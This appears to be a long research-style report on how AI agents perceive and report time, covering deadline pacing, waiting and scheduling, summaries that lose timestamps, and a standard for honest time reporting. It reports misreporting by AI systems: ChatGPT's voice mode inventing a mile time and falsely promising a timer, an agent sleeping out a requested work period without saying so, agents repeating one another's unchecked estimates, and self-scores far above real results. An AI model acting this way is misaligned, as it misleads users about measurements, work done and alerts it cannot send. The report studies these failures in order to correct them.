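A time limit can change an agent's work even if the agent never reaches it. Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft task, on a scale where 100 is the estimated best attainable result, when its prompt gave it eight hours instead of four. Yet 38 of its 48 runs with the eight-hour limit finished within four hours, and no run reached its limit. With the four-hour limit, it often stopped after about an hour. Cole and colleagues conclude that Opus reads the deadline early and paces its work to fit. GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked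 for the same time and scored the same whether the limit was eight hours or sixteen.

### Swapping the harnesses

Fable ran in Claude Code and the other two agents in Codex, so the harness might have caused part of the difference. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko therefore ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 tasks, with requested working times of up to 80 minutes. The table compares the same 98 combinations of task and requested time for each model.

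| Model and harness | On time | Typical deviation | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 5% | 3.14 | 1.2 times |
| Fable 5.1 in Codex | 1% | 2.99 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 61% | 1.10 | 12.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code | 27% | 1.34 | 8.7 times |

Both models responded more to the requested time in Codex, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between the models. The swapped runs also used a different online service, where each of Astra's steps typically took 25 seconds. That makes a 75-second request hard to meet. When the researchers repeated some of Fable's original runs through that service, Fable responded to longer requests almost as it had before.

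Fable's transcripts suggest that it ran long partly because it often started counting only when it first checked the clock, after it had already spent time thinking. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question in Codex, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself against the requested time, and answered after 15 minutes. A harness that put the start time and the current time in the context could prevent this mistake, but the experiment didn't test that.

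Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that reinforcement learning could teach an agent to control its running time by rewarding it for following duration instructions. The results from *Timely Machine* make this plausible, at least for short tasks. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko add that this control makes agents easier to direct, but that agents could also misuse it, so it needs safety testing.

### Ending on time without working

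An agent can fill a requested working time by waiting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read transcripts to see how agents spent their time, and counted a run as working if the result changed during the last fifth of the run or a necessary job was still running then. Of the 158 Astra runs they could classify, there were 14 in which the agent used an explicit sleep command after it appeared to have finished, and 74 in which it went back over earlier work.

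Astra ended on time in 49 runs that used tools for longer tasks. It was still working in 11 of them, rechecking in 24 and sleeping in 14, which were all of its sleeping runs. Sol slept in 3 of 13 comparable runs. Fable was on time in only four, and it was working in all of them. The samples are small and come mostly from three benchmarks, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

Rechecking an answer can be useful or just a way to fill time, and the transcripts do not always show which. Some waiting could also go undetected, because an agent that produces no output for a minute may be either reasoning or waiting. In one run, Fable was asked to spend 75 seconds on a science question. It had its answer after about 20 seconds, then kept checking the clock until the time was up. Whether an agent tells the user that it waited is a separate question of honesty.

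### When more time improves the result

In AgentTime, the longest requested working time was typically 16 times the shortest, but agents scored the same at both on nearly two thirds of tasks. They scored higher with the longest time on 23% to 25% of tasks, depending on the agent. Astra scored higher on 23%, the same on 64%, and so lower on about 13%. Each agent tried each task only once at each requested time, so some of these differences must be due to chance. If chance raised scores as often as it lowered them, and extra time never did harm, the extra time helped Astra on only about 10% of tasks.

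Many of those tasks have a single right answer or a pass mark, so more work on a finished solution can't improve the result. Stopping early can still lower the score. Fable scored 36% on one computer-use task when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

Cole and colleagues tested six models at different time limits on the open-ended tasks of *OWE-Bench*, and all six scored higher with more time. Each doubling of the limit added roughly 5 points for the two GPT models. For the Claude models, the gain per doubling grew from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest. Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at limits up to an eighth of the full time, but Fable led by 10 points at the full limit. A ranking of agents at one deadline may therefore not apply at another.

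Agents often leave time unused even when they could improve the result. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 665 runs on research-engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs, the agent decided to stop, typically after about a third of the time allowed. It usually stopped right after submitting work, whether or not that submission had improved its score. Agents checked the clock in only 10% of runs.

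Zheng and colleagues compared the runs that stopped with runs of the same model on the same task that had similar scores at that point but kept going. The continuing runs gained 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline. On a second benchmark, with a 20-hour limit, the gain was 7.2 points. The continuing agents may have had better ideas left to try, so the agents that stopped might not have gained as much if they had continued.

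An agent may also stop early because it underestimates how fast it works. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent that declared its research project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. The agent could check the clock at any time. The paper suggests that agents don't recognize how much they can do in a few hours, such as rereading and editing a paper hundreds of times. This fits AgentTime's finding that agents usually overestimate how long their work will take.

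### What to ask for

For a closed task, such as a multiple-choice question, a user normally wants the right answer as soon as the agent has it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko agree, although their experiment counts an early answer as a miss. On such tasks, Fable, which stops when it has finished, may serve the user better than Astra, which keeps to the requested time. A sensible request would be "take up to 20 minutes, but stop when you are confident".

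For open-ended work, such as making a program faster, the user has a reason to want the agent to work for the whole period. The request should say what to do with spare time, for example trying another approach or testing unusual inputs. If the agent stops early anyway, the harness can start a new attempt with the time left. In Zheng and colleagues' replay of recorded runs, starting new attempts this way raised scores by 4.4 points on the first benchmark and 3.5 on the second.

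Extra time eventually stops being worthwhile. On two of Cole and colleagues' tasks, designing concrete buildings and laying out pages, scores rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a full-length run but only 2 in the last. One more hour in a new run added half a point. Some agents on the aircraft task also kept working after reaching their best design and submitted a worse one. An agent given hours to work should therefore save its best version as it goes. Zheng and colleagues found that keeping the last attempt instead of the best one lowered scores by about 8 points.

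## Waiting and scheduling in long-running agents

An agent on a long job may spend most of its time waiting. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 sessions of coding agents in everyday use. In the median session, the model or a tool was running only 20% of the time. The agents spent much of the rest waiting for a person's approval, another agent's result or the next instruction, sometimes overnight.

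A model can't wake itself, so other software has to decide when it runs again. There are four common arrangements.

| Method | How it works | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep command | A tool call returns after a set time | One model call afterwards | The agent picks the wrong length, or the harness cuts off the call |
| Repeated checking | The agent looks, sleeps briefly and looks again | One model call per check | The agent checks too often, notices late or gives up |
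| Notification | The agent ends its turn, and the harness calls the model when something happens | One model call per event | The notification never comes, and the agent never resumes |
| Scheduled restart | A scheduler starts the agent at a set time | One or more calls per run, plus rereading any notes | The run is missed or duplicated, or its instructions are out of date |

### A 40-minute build

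Suppose an agent starts a software build that takes 40 minutes. If the agent checks the build every 30 seconds, the model runs 80 times, and the first 79 checks show only that the build is still running. If the harness instead calls the model when the build ends, the model runs once.

Each check also makes the context longer. If the context has *S* tokens at the first check and every check adds *h*, then *n* checks process

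*nS* + *hn*(*n* − 1)/2

input tokens. With *S* at 20,000 and *h* at 150, the 80 checks process about 2.07 million tokens, compared with about 20,000 for the single call.

Checking less often costs less but delays the discovery. With an interval *p* and a job of length *T*, the agent makes about *T*/*p* checks and notices the end *p*/2 late on average. If one check is as costly as *w* minutes of delay, the total cost in minutes is

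*wT*/*p* + *p*/2

which is lowest when *p* = √(2*wT*). For the build, a *w* of 0.8 minutes gives an interval of 8 minutes, or five checks and an average delay of 4 minutes. This assumes that the agent has no idea when the build will end. With a good forecast, it should save its checks for around the expected time.

Another approach is to double the interval after every check that finds no change. Starting at 30 seconds, the agent would check after 0.5, 1.5, 3.5, 7.5, 15.5, 31.5 and 63.5 minutes. It would make only seven calls, but it would discover the finished build 23.5 minutes late. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (2026) warns about this kind of delay after a long period without change.

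Prompt caching complicates the choice of how long to sleep. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces one harness's instructions for its wake-up tool. For a job of about 8 minutes, they recommend two sleeps of about 270 seconds instead of eight of 60 seconds. They also treat 300 seconds as a threshold, apparently because the cached context expires then. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and each check renews the cache, two checks cost a fifth as much as one call after the cache has expired. Nine 270-second sleeps would cover the 40-minute build for slightly less than one uncached call. For waits beyond about 45 minutes, a single long sleep is cheaper.

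### Sleeping, watching and being woken

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents behave when they have to watch for an event. Its 100 tasks use imitation websites, and in a typical one, the agent must report when a share price reaches $500. In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching at the end.

Each agent had two versions, one with a sleep command and one with a tool called `wait_for`, which checks the page's text for changes once a second and queries the model about any it finds. The table gives GPT-5.4's results on tasks of up to 10 minutes, then on the same tasks stretched to 40 minutes.

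| | Sleep, 10 minutes | `wait_for`, 10 minutes | Sleep, 40 minutes | `wait_for`, 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 68 | 75 | 56 | 69 |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 42 seconds | 52 seconds | 39 seconds | 55 seconds |

The sleep command was inefficient mainly because agents slept for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time or not at all. On the 40-minute tasks, most failures with the sleep command happened because agents gave up before the event. GPT-5.4 sometimes reported that it had not found the message it was watching for and stopped, as though the user had asked it to look only once.

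Watching a page can also fail when the agent has to act to find the information, such as by opening each conversation to look for an attachment. All three models in the study did worse on these tasks with `wait_for`, probably because nothing changed on the page the tool was watching. GPT-5.4's success rate was 50% with the tool and 60% without it.

Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, simulated waits of up to a day with one small model. The agent had to report a code that a remote job would return when it finished. The table shows the average number of tokens per task.

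| Method | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every 15 minutes, keeping all earlier checks | 273 | 925 | 6,169 | 152,025 |
| Check every 15 minutes, seeing only the latest status | 198 | 626 | 2,089 | 11,881 |
| A script calls the agent when the job ends | 203 | 204 | 202 | 212 |
| A shared task board | 915 | 922 | 947 | 923 |

The agents could also wait inside a single tool call, which worked for the 10-minute job. Waiting this way failed for all the longer jobs only because Hunt and colleagues assumed that such calls time out after an hour.

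The task board is their own design. An agent writes down what it is waiting for and ends its turn. When something finishes, a second model reads the notes and wakes the agents that were waiting for it. The board costs about 4.5 times as much as a plain script, but it lets an agent describe what it is waiting for in ordinary language that people and other agents can read.

In a separate test, the second model never woke the wrong agent, but it missed 9 of 250 wake-ups (3.6%). Missing a wake-up is worse than waking the wrong agent, because the agent that should have woken can wait forever. A fallback timer limits the wait. If the build agent also had a timer set for 60 minutes, a lost notification would delay it by 20 minutes.

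A job can also finish just before the agent starts waiting for it, so the agent misses the notification. The board therefore checks earlier events whenever an agent registers a new wait. But a notification can still be wrong even if it arrives on time. Hunt and colleagues examined 16 real delegations, three of which failed, and found that the board had recorded all three failures as "done".

### Gaia2 and the cost of thinking

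The model's thinking time hardly matters in the build example, but it matters much more in Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, *Gaia2*, 2026). The agent works in a simulated phone with apps such as email, messages and shopping. The clock keeps running while the model generates text, so a message can arrive or a deadline can pass before the model finishes reasoning. If the model's provider has an outage, the simulation pauses and later moves the clock forward by the generation time alone. *SCLATE* (2026) adds that the clock speeds up only when the agent calls a wait tool.

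One group of tests, called Time, checks whether agents act at the right moment. In one scenario, the agent must message the colleagues the user is meeting that day and ask who will order the cab. If nobody has replied after three minutes, the agent must order it. The grading software allows some tolerance but fails an agent that acts too early or too late.

The table compares scores on these scenarios with scores on Execution, which tests long sequences of actions.

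| Model | Execution | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 7.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 8.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, extended thinking | 62.1% | 8.5% |

More reasoning made GPT-5 better at the tasks but less likely to complete them on time. With the clock stopped during generation, its score at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, while Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore complete about a third of the scenarios, but it was too slow when the clock was running. It still failed nearly two thirds without any delay, so speed was only part of the problem. Some scenarios also require several actions at almost the same moment, which the test harness could not perform because it allowed only one tool call at a time.

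When a benchmark runs in real time, an agent's score depends on the provider's hardware as well as the model. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting every model turn as 30 simulated seconds. A missed deadline in its simulated office then reflects poor judgment or doing tasks in the wrong order. The drawback is that ten minutes of reasoning takes up no more simulated time than one second of reasoning.

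Newer Gaia2 scores are higher but hard to compare. As of June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* had no entries from after September 2025, and its best Time score was 8.5%. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported 21.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 25.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 28.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each in a simple agent loop. The paper's own system, in which helper agents can ask a coordinator for new instructions partway through, reached 37.5% with Gemini 3 Flash.

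All these percentages are multiples of 1/32, so the test probably had 32 Time scenarios. If so, 37.5% is 12 successes and 25.0% is 8, a difference that could easily be chance. The new system solved one more scenario with the first DeepSeek model and the same number with the second. None of these figures comes from the current leading models.

Even a fast agent can miss a deadline if it waits for information before acting. *BizAgentBench* (2026) describes an order in which one unit must arrive by minute 2. Priority delivery takes one minute but must be booked by minute 0, and the warehouse result arrives at minute 1. An agent that waits for the result can no longer book priority delivery, and ordinary delivery takes three minutes. To meet the deadline, it must reserve priority delivery before it knows which unit to send.

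### Misjudged pauses and early deliveries

The AI Village is a long-running public project in which agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat. In preliminary work on AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined what the agents said about time in the Village's logs. Agents reported their working time accurately when timestamps were present. But across 6,070 logged pauses, when agents had chosen to stay idle, the geometric mean gap between estimated and real time more than doubled.

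This is unsurprising, since a pause leaves almost no trace in the context. However, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko don't give the size of either error, say whether agents guessed too long or too short, or give separate results for each model. Timestamps were also not the only difference between the pauses and the working periods.

Tekofsky cautions in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the project provides examples of what agents can do, not controlled measurements. The Village runs only one copy of each model, and that copy's accumulated memory may shape its behaviour. The agents also influence one another, including by repeating each other's claims about time.

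*Vending-Bench* (2025), in which agents run a simulated vending business over a long period, shows what can follow from a mistake about time. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested. Typically, the agent misread its situation, for example by believing that an order had arrived when it had not, and then got stuck on irrelevant activities or abandoned the business.

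The failures were not directly connected to the context filling up. The agent may have treated an expected delivery date as a record that the delivery had arrived, much as the assistant in the video example could mistake its forecast for a fact. Checking the stock before acting would catch the error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the result shows that this type of failure can happen, but not how often it happens with current agents.

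### Times lost in a summary

When a long job fills the context, the harness usually replaces the older history with a summary. The summary has to keep the events that matter to the task, but it can easily omit when they happened. It also shortens the transcript, whose length agents might otherwise use to estimate elapsed time, so an agent may see only a few paragraphs about a six-hour job. The large errors on AgentTime's scrubbed transcripts suggest that losing this information could matter a lot, although those transcripts had not been summarized.

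The first column below shows what a summary might contain at 3 p.m. on 4 December, and the second shows the same facts with their times.

| Times lost | Times kept |
|---|---|
| The build is running and will take 40 minutes. | The build started at 14:02 UTC on 4 December. Forecast at the start: 40 minutes. No end recorded. |
| Seats are available. | Seats were available at 13:20 UTC on 4 December. |
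| The supplier will deliver tomorrow. | On 3 December the supplier promised delivery on 4 December. No arrival recorded. |
| The user needs the report in two hours. | The report is due at 16:30 UTC on 4 December. |

By 3 p.m. the build in the first row is probably over, and the delivery in the third is due today. An agent with only the first column would have no reason to check on either one. The "no end recorded" notes distinguish what the agent expects from what it has observed. A harness should also record when it wrote the summary and, as Codex can, add a fresh clock reading after the summary.

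It is safer to keep these times outside the summary, in fields that software fills in. Each task on Hunt and colleagues' board has such a field for the time of its latest update. A start time written in the task's description is less safe, because every update replaces the whole description and erases the start time unless the agent repeats it. In a simulation, Hunt and colleagues also found that an agent could resume from a short note instead of its full history, but only if the note listed the facts it needed.

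### Scheduled and recurring tasks

Several products let users save a prompt and run it at set times. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a scheduled prompt runs between turns, so if the agent is busy at 9 a.m., the prompt waits until the agent finishes. Claude Code also shifts run times so that sessions don't all contact its servers at once. The agent therefore can't assume that the scheduled time is the current time. For jobs that need watching, Anthropic offers a tool that runs a script in the background and passes each line of its output to the model, so the model doesn't have to keep checking.

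Agents can also miss scheduled runs. According to Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks*, tasks in its Cortex Code agent run only while the program is open and the computer is awake. After an interruption, the program catches up on the latest missed run of each task and discards the older ones.

Suppose a task summarizes the last 24 hours of sales at 9 a.m. every day, and the user's laptop is closed from Sunday evening until noon on Thursday. The catch-up run covers Wednesday noon to Thursday noon, so no report covers the 75 hours from Sunday's run to Wednesday noon. Friday's run then counts three hours of Thursday morning a second time. One of Anthropic's example tasks has a better instruction, to review the changes "since the last run". This works best if the harness stores the time of the last successful run, because a run that crashed may have skipped some changes.

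The same action can also happen twice. Snowflake stores tasks separately on each computer, so a user who sets up the same task on two machines will get two runs. If a laptop sleeps through a daily 9 a.m. task and wakes at 8:55 the next morning, the catch-up run and that day's normal run may start five minutes apart. Clock changes can repeat or skip an early-morning run. A duplicate payment is worse than a duplicate sales report. To prevent duplicates, the harness can give each occurrence a fixed label, such as "rent, December 2026", and the payment software can reject any payment whose label it has already processed.

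Words like "tomorrow" cause a different error. On Monday, a user might write the prompt "send me the agenda for tomorrow's meeting" and schedule it to run on Tuesday at 8 a.m. If the run starts a new session with only the saved prompt, the model will probably look for a meeting on Wednesday. As with saved notes, the harness could replace "tomorrow" with Tuesday's date.

That fix would break a recurring task such as "summarize yesterday's sales", where the date has to move forward with each run. If Wednesday's run starts late, on Thursday, "yesterday" should still mean Tuesday. A harness should therefore give the model the time the user wrote the instruction, the time the run was due and the time it started.

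Developers can test these cases without waiting days. *SCLATE* supplies a simulated date to Claude Code and Codex through the system prompt and the computer's clock commands, and the harness's scheduled jobs follow the same simulated time. A developer could use this to run a week of daily tasks, skip three of them and check what the agent reports on the fourth day.

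## Reporting time and the state of the world honestly

A missed run or a lost notification does less harm if the agent tells the user about it. Conversational systems sometimes instead report times they never measured or promise work that isn't running. In the best-known case, ChatGPT claimed to have a timer when it did not.

### The ChatGPT timer

In spring 2026, the TikTok user Husk posted a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode agreed to time a mile run, made up a result and insisted that it had kept track. *Mostly Human* host Laurie Segall played the video to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year*, Altman called it "a known issue", said the voice model could not start a timer or keep track of time, and said a fix might take "another year". Tech Newsday's *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time* (2026) covered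 the interview on 10 April, so the year he estimated has not yet passed.

Husk then played Altman's remarks to ChatGPT, which replied that Altman meant other voice models and added, "I definitely have a time capability." Husk asked it to time another mile, announced almost immediately that the run was over, and got a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds. That is an ordinary time for an amateur runner. The model probably based it on what it had learned about mile runs, since it had no measurement of this one.

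OpenAI has since released two new generations of its voice model, GPT-Live-1 in July and GPT-Live-1.1 in October. Both can listen and speak at once. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (OpenAI, 2026) credits this design with "a better sense of time" in the context of conversational timing, such as when to pause or interrupt. To run a kitchen timer, a voice assistant needs software that keeps counting and sounds an alarm when nobody is talking.

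The July models had little access to tools of their own and could not run code, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), so they would have had to pass a timer request to another model. The design allows this by running tools and delegated work separately from the audio, so a slow tool does not interrupt the conversation (Uberti and Malkani, *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, 2026).

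However, OpenAI's late-October help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, does not list a timer, and neither do the entries from mid-August to 30 October in its *ChatGPT release notes*. The closest additions are better use of the user's local time and scheduled tasks for free users. Those tasks run within flexible time windows, so they would not suit someone timing biscuits in the oven. Husk tested GPT-Live-1 within a day of its release, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* reports that the question was how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen". The model answered two instead of four, which doesn't show whether it would still invent a mile time.

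### Four kinds of false report

ChatGPT invented the mile time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds. A system that reports a time this way makes two claims, one about how long something took and one about where the figure came from. Even if the run had happened to take exactly 7 minutes and 42 seconds, ChatGPT's claim to have timed it would still have been false.

A promise of background work can also be false. In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence*, a reporter asked ChatGPT's voice mode for a ten-minute timer. It said it had started one and would announce when the time was up. But the model had ended its turn without scheduling anything to run it again, and half an hour later there had been no alert. When the reporter questioned it, ChatGPT maintained that it had timed the ten minutes perfectly.

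These promises are now harder for users to judge because parts of ChatGPT work in the background. *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* (Forlini, 2026) describes a desktop version in which agents carry out tasks while the user keeps talking. In ChatGPT's Work mode, a task started by voice can continue after the call ends. "I'll let you know when it's done" may therefore be true in one part of the app and false in another.

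An agent can also state an old observation as a present fact. The agents that Su and colleagues tested did this when they treated past appointments as upcoming. An agent can do the same with a forecast, as with the undelivered order in *Vending-Bench*. An honest report only has to say when the agent last checked; deciding when to check again is a separate matter.

Finally, an agent can mislead by leaving something out. A user who asks for an hour of work and receives the result an hour later will assume that the agent worked the whole hour. In AgentTime, GPT-6 Astra sometimes slept until the time was up. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave whether agents tell users about this to future work, so the experiment doesn't show that agents conceal it. They also caution that neither sleeping nor stopping early is evidence that an agent is trying to evade monitoring.

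### How one agent's estimate becomes three

False reports can spread when agents work together. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found an example in their preliminary work on logs from the AI Village, where agents share a group chat. One agent claimed to have worked for "80+ minutes" when 74 minutes had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it.

The claim was only about 8% too high, so it probably did no harm. But someone reading the chat would have seen three agents agree on a figure that only one of them had estimated. The second agent can't have checked it properly against the timestamps, which give 74 minutes.

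This seems to happen often in the logs. After an agent acknowledged another's time estimate, its own next estimate fell within 2 minutes of that number, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. If the cases were poorly matched, some of this agreement may not be copying, because agents working on the same task often spend about the same time on it.

Asking several agents for an estimate loses its main benefit if they copy each other. Suppose three agents make independent estimates, each typically off by a factor of 2, with errors that are normal on a log scale. The geometric mean of their estimates is typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. If two of them copy the first, the group's answer is still typically off by a factor of 2, but it looks better supported because all three agree.

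Copying a number is harmless when it originally came from a clock, so an agent should pass on the source with the number, for example "74 minutes, from the session log". If no agent has a clock reading, the harness can collect each agent's estimate before showing that agent the others' estimates.

### Lies, errors and invention

Lying is usually defined as asserting something one believes to be false in order to make the listener believe it. A speaker who believes the false statement is mistaken. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a third possibility, using the word "bullshit" for talk produced without regard for whether it is true.

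ChatGPT's answer doesn't help to choose between them, because the same model invented the timer. According to The Mary Sue, Husk asked ChatGPT whether Altman was lying, and it denied that either of them was.

To show that ChatGPT lied, we would need evidence that it internally represented having no timer while claiming to have one. Written reasoning such as "I have no timer, so I will make up a likely time" would be strong evidence, but there is no such record from the voice conversations. A conflict between a model's reasoning and its answer isn't enough by itself. DeepSeek-V4-Flash often contradicted its own correct reasoning about past appointments, but it had no apparent reason to deceive anyone, so it more likely failed to use that reasoning in its answer.

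An experimenter could also look for signs of intent by varying what the user can check. If ChatGPT was less likely to claim it had timed a run when the user mentioned holding a stopwatch, that would suggest it was adjusting the claim to avoid being caught. It could still be responding to the wording alone, so the test would need several differently worded versions.

The error view requires ChatGPT to have made something like a sincere mistake about its abilities. Its persistence fits this, because it kept claiming to have a timer even after hearing Altman deny it. But training that rewards confident, helpful replies could produce the same words. Tech Newsday attributes the behaviour to hallucination, meaning fluent but false output, and sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Sycophancy may explain why ChatGPT accepted the task, but not why it kept contradicting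 a user who insisted that it had no timer.

Frankfurt's view is easy to test. If the model has no regard for how long the run really took, it should give about the same answers for runs of five seconds, five minutes and twenty minutes. The model reported 7 minutes 42 seconds for a run that ended almost immediately, which fits this account better than the other two, but that is only one run. A model without a clock would also fail to track the true duration if it were guessing honestly, so the test has to record whether the model presents the number as a guess.

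Some false reports about finished work look more like errors. In preliminary work with ProgramBench, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to score their own attempts to rebuild programs without access to the hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. Opus 5 usually rated itself too low, such as 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. On one large program, both models recognized that the work had gone badly but guessed about 70%; the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

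Wanting to look good would not explain Opus 5's low scores. The wording of the question may have contributed, since asking "How well did you do?" after the work is finished can imply that something went wrong. An agent that reports a job as complete may simply be a poor judge of its own work.

The companies' published rules can be applied without settling the question of intent. OpenAI's Model Spec asks the company's models to be open about their capabilities, confidence and actions, and to admit when they can't fully do what a user requests. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks for similar honesty about what Claude did and how sure it is. Its definition of deception includes false impressions that Claude deliberately creates through true statements or selective emphasis.

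ChatGPT's promise to run a timer breaks OpenAI's rule whether or not it was a lie. Under both documents, an agent that was asked to wait an hour but waited only forty minutes should say so, because the user would want to know. OpenAI is also responsible for the timer promise, since it knew by April that ChatGPT was claiming an ability it lacked.

### A standard for reporting time

A workable standard has two rules. When an agent reports a duration, it should say whether it measured, calculated, inferred or guessed the figure. When it reports a fact that can change, it should say when it observed that fact. The table applies the first rule to the video conversion.

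| Source of the figure | What the agent needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | A timer or a logged duration | "The program's log gives a running time of 38 minutes." |
| Calculated | Recorded times for the start and end | "It ran from 14:00 to 14:38, so it took 38 minutes." |
| Inferred | Clues that limit or suggest the answer | "It took at least 30 minutes, because it wrote files at 14:05 and 14:35." |
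| Guessed | General knowledge only | "Conversions like this often take about half an hour, but I have no times for this one." |

The boundaries are not always clear, so an agent that is unsure should use the weaker description. A duration calculated from a guessed start time is also a guess, even if the end time is real.

Suppose an agent is moving a company's database to a new server and sends this report at 16:40:

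> I've spent about two hours on the database move. All tests pass and the backup is running. I'll let you know when it's finished.

Each sentence could mislead the user. A report that meets the standard might read:

> This is my status at 16:40 UTC. I worked from 14:55 to 16:10 (75 minutes by the session log) and have been waiting for the backup since. The tests passed at 15:50, but I have since changed two files and have not rerun the tests. The backup was still running when I last checked, at 16:10. I guess from its size that it will finish around 17:30. I won't resume automatically when it does, so I'll need you to message me then.

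The "two hours" of work included half an hour of waiting. "All tests pass" was true of the files before they changed, and the agent had not checked the backup for 30 minutes. It had also promised an alert it could not send. A better agent would check the backup and rerun the tests before reporting, but the second version is honest even if the agent can't do that.

A request for elapsed time has to let the system say that it didn't measure it. AgentTime's question about finished runs ended with "return minutes = <Number of minutes>", which makes sense in a test of accuracy. In a product, a form that accepts only a number would make an unmeasured answer look like a measurement, so the form should include a field for the number's source.

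### Whether qualifications make reports useless

The obvious objection to the corrected report is that it is too long, at about three times the length of the original. If an agent qualified every sentence, readers would soon ignore the qualifications.

But most of the extra length isn't necessary. A qualification belongs in the report if it could change what the reader does next. If the user only wants to know whether the move is on track, the agent could write:

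> Tests passed at 15:50, before my last two edits. Backup still running at 16:10. I can't alert you, so please check back.

This version has 22 words, two fewer than the original. One timestamp at the top can also cover every fact the agent checked at that moment, and a time taken from a clock needs no hedge. In the biscuit example, "I can't run a timer, so please use your phone" is shorter than ChatGPT's false promise.

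The objection is valid for warnings that never vary. OpenAI's help page for voice tells users to check important information, especially if it is time-sensitive. This is sensible, but it applies equally to a time read from a clock and a time the model made up. Suppose an agent sends 20 reports, and 4 of them contain guesses. With only a general warning, the user has to check all 20 or risk relying on a guess. If the agent labels the guesses accurately, the user needs to check only those 4.

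A model that invents a measurement can just as easily label it "measured", so the harness should control that label and attach it only when the log contains the readings. The harness can also check promises, by blocking "I'll let you know" unless a timer, notification or scheduled run exists. Software can't as easily verify that an inference is sound, so the user still has to judge inferences from the clues the agent gives.

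## Models built to track time directly

Two designs from 2026 convey time to the model without writing it into the context as text. One gives the model a steady stream of sound and video that continues when nobody is speaking. The other feeds the number of elapsed seconds directly into the model's internal activations.

### A conversation in 200-millisecond slices

Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (2026) previews a system that listens, watches and speaks at the same time. The lab, an AI company that Mira Murati founded, says the model has "a direct sense of elapsed time". The system divides a conversation into slices of 200 milliseconds, called micro-turns, and repeats the same steps for each:

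1. It takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, along with any video or text.
2. The model processes this slice together with the slices already in its context.
3. The model produces its own next slice of output, which may be speech or silence.
4. The next slice arrives, whether or not anyone has spoken.

The gap between speakers in conversation is most often about 200 milliseconds, according to *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (2026), so a slice is about as long as a normal pause.

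Silent slices stay in the context too, so their number gives a regular count of time. After *t* seconds, the context has gained

*n* = *t*/0.2 = 5*t*

slices. Ten seconds of silence add 50 slices and ten minutes add 3,000. The identical-text argument therefore doesn't apply while the session is open, because the model's input after a short pause differs from its input after a long one.

A model that must respond every 200 milliseconds has little time to reason. The lab's system passes slower work, such as web searches and tool calls, to a second model that runs in the background and shares the same context. Meanwhile, the model that talks to the user keeps receiving slices. If the user in the video example had stayed on a call for the three hours after starting the conversion, the context would have gained 54,000 slices, while a turn-based assistant would have received nothing.

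The need for speed also limits the size of the talking model. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* reports that the model has 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token, and that the lab has larger versions it can't yet run fast enough.

*RUBATO* (2026) separates the two speeds in another way, by letting a model's thinking run on a different clock from its speech. A system built this way can still estimate elapsed time by counting speech frames, but not by counting thinking tokens.

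The slices make it possible to count time, but the model still has to learn to use them. Language models are poor at counting their own words, and the published design includes nothing that adds up the slices. Suppose the model's estimates had a standard deviation of 15%, like those of the person in the earlier timing example. Its estimate of a four-second interval would typically be off by 0.6 seconds, or 3 slices, which hardly matters, but its estimate of a ten-minute interval would be off by 90 seconds, or 450 slices, which is too much for timing a boiled egg.

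### What TimeSpeak shows

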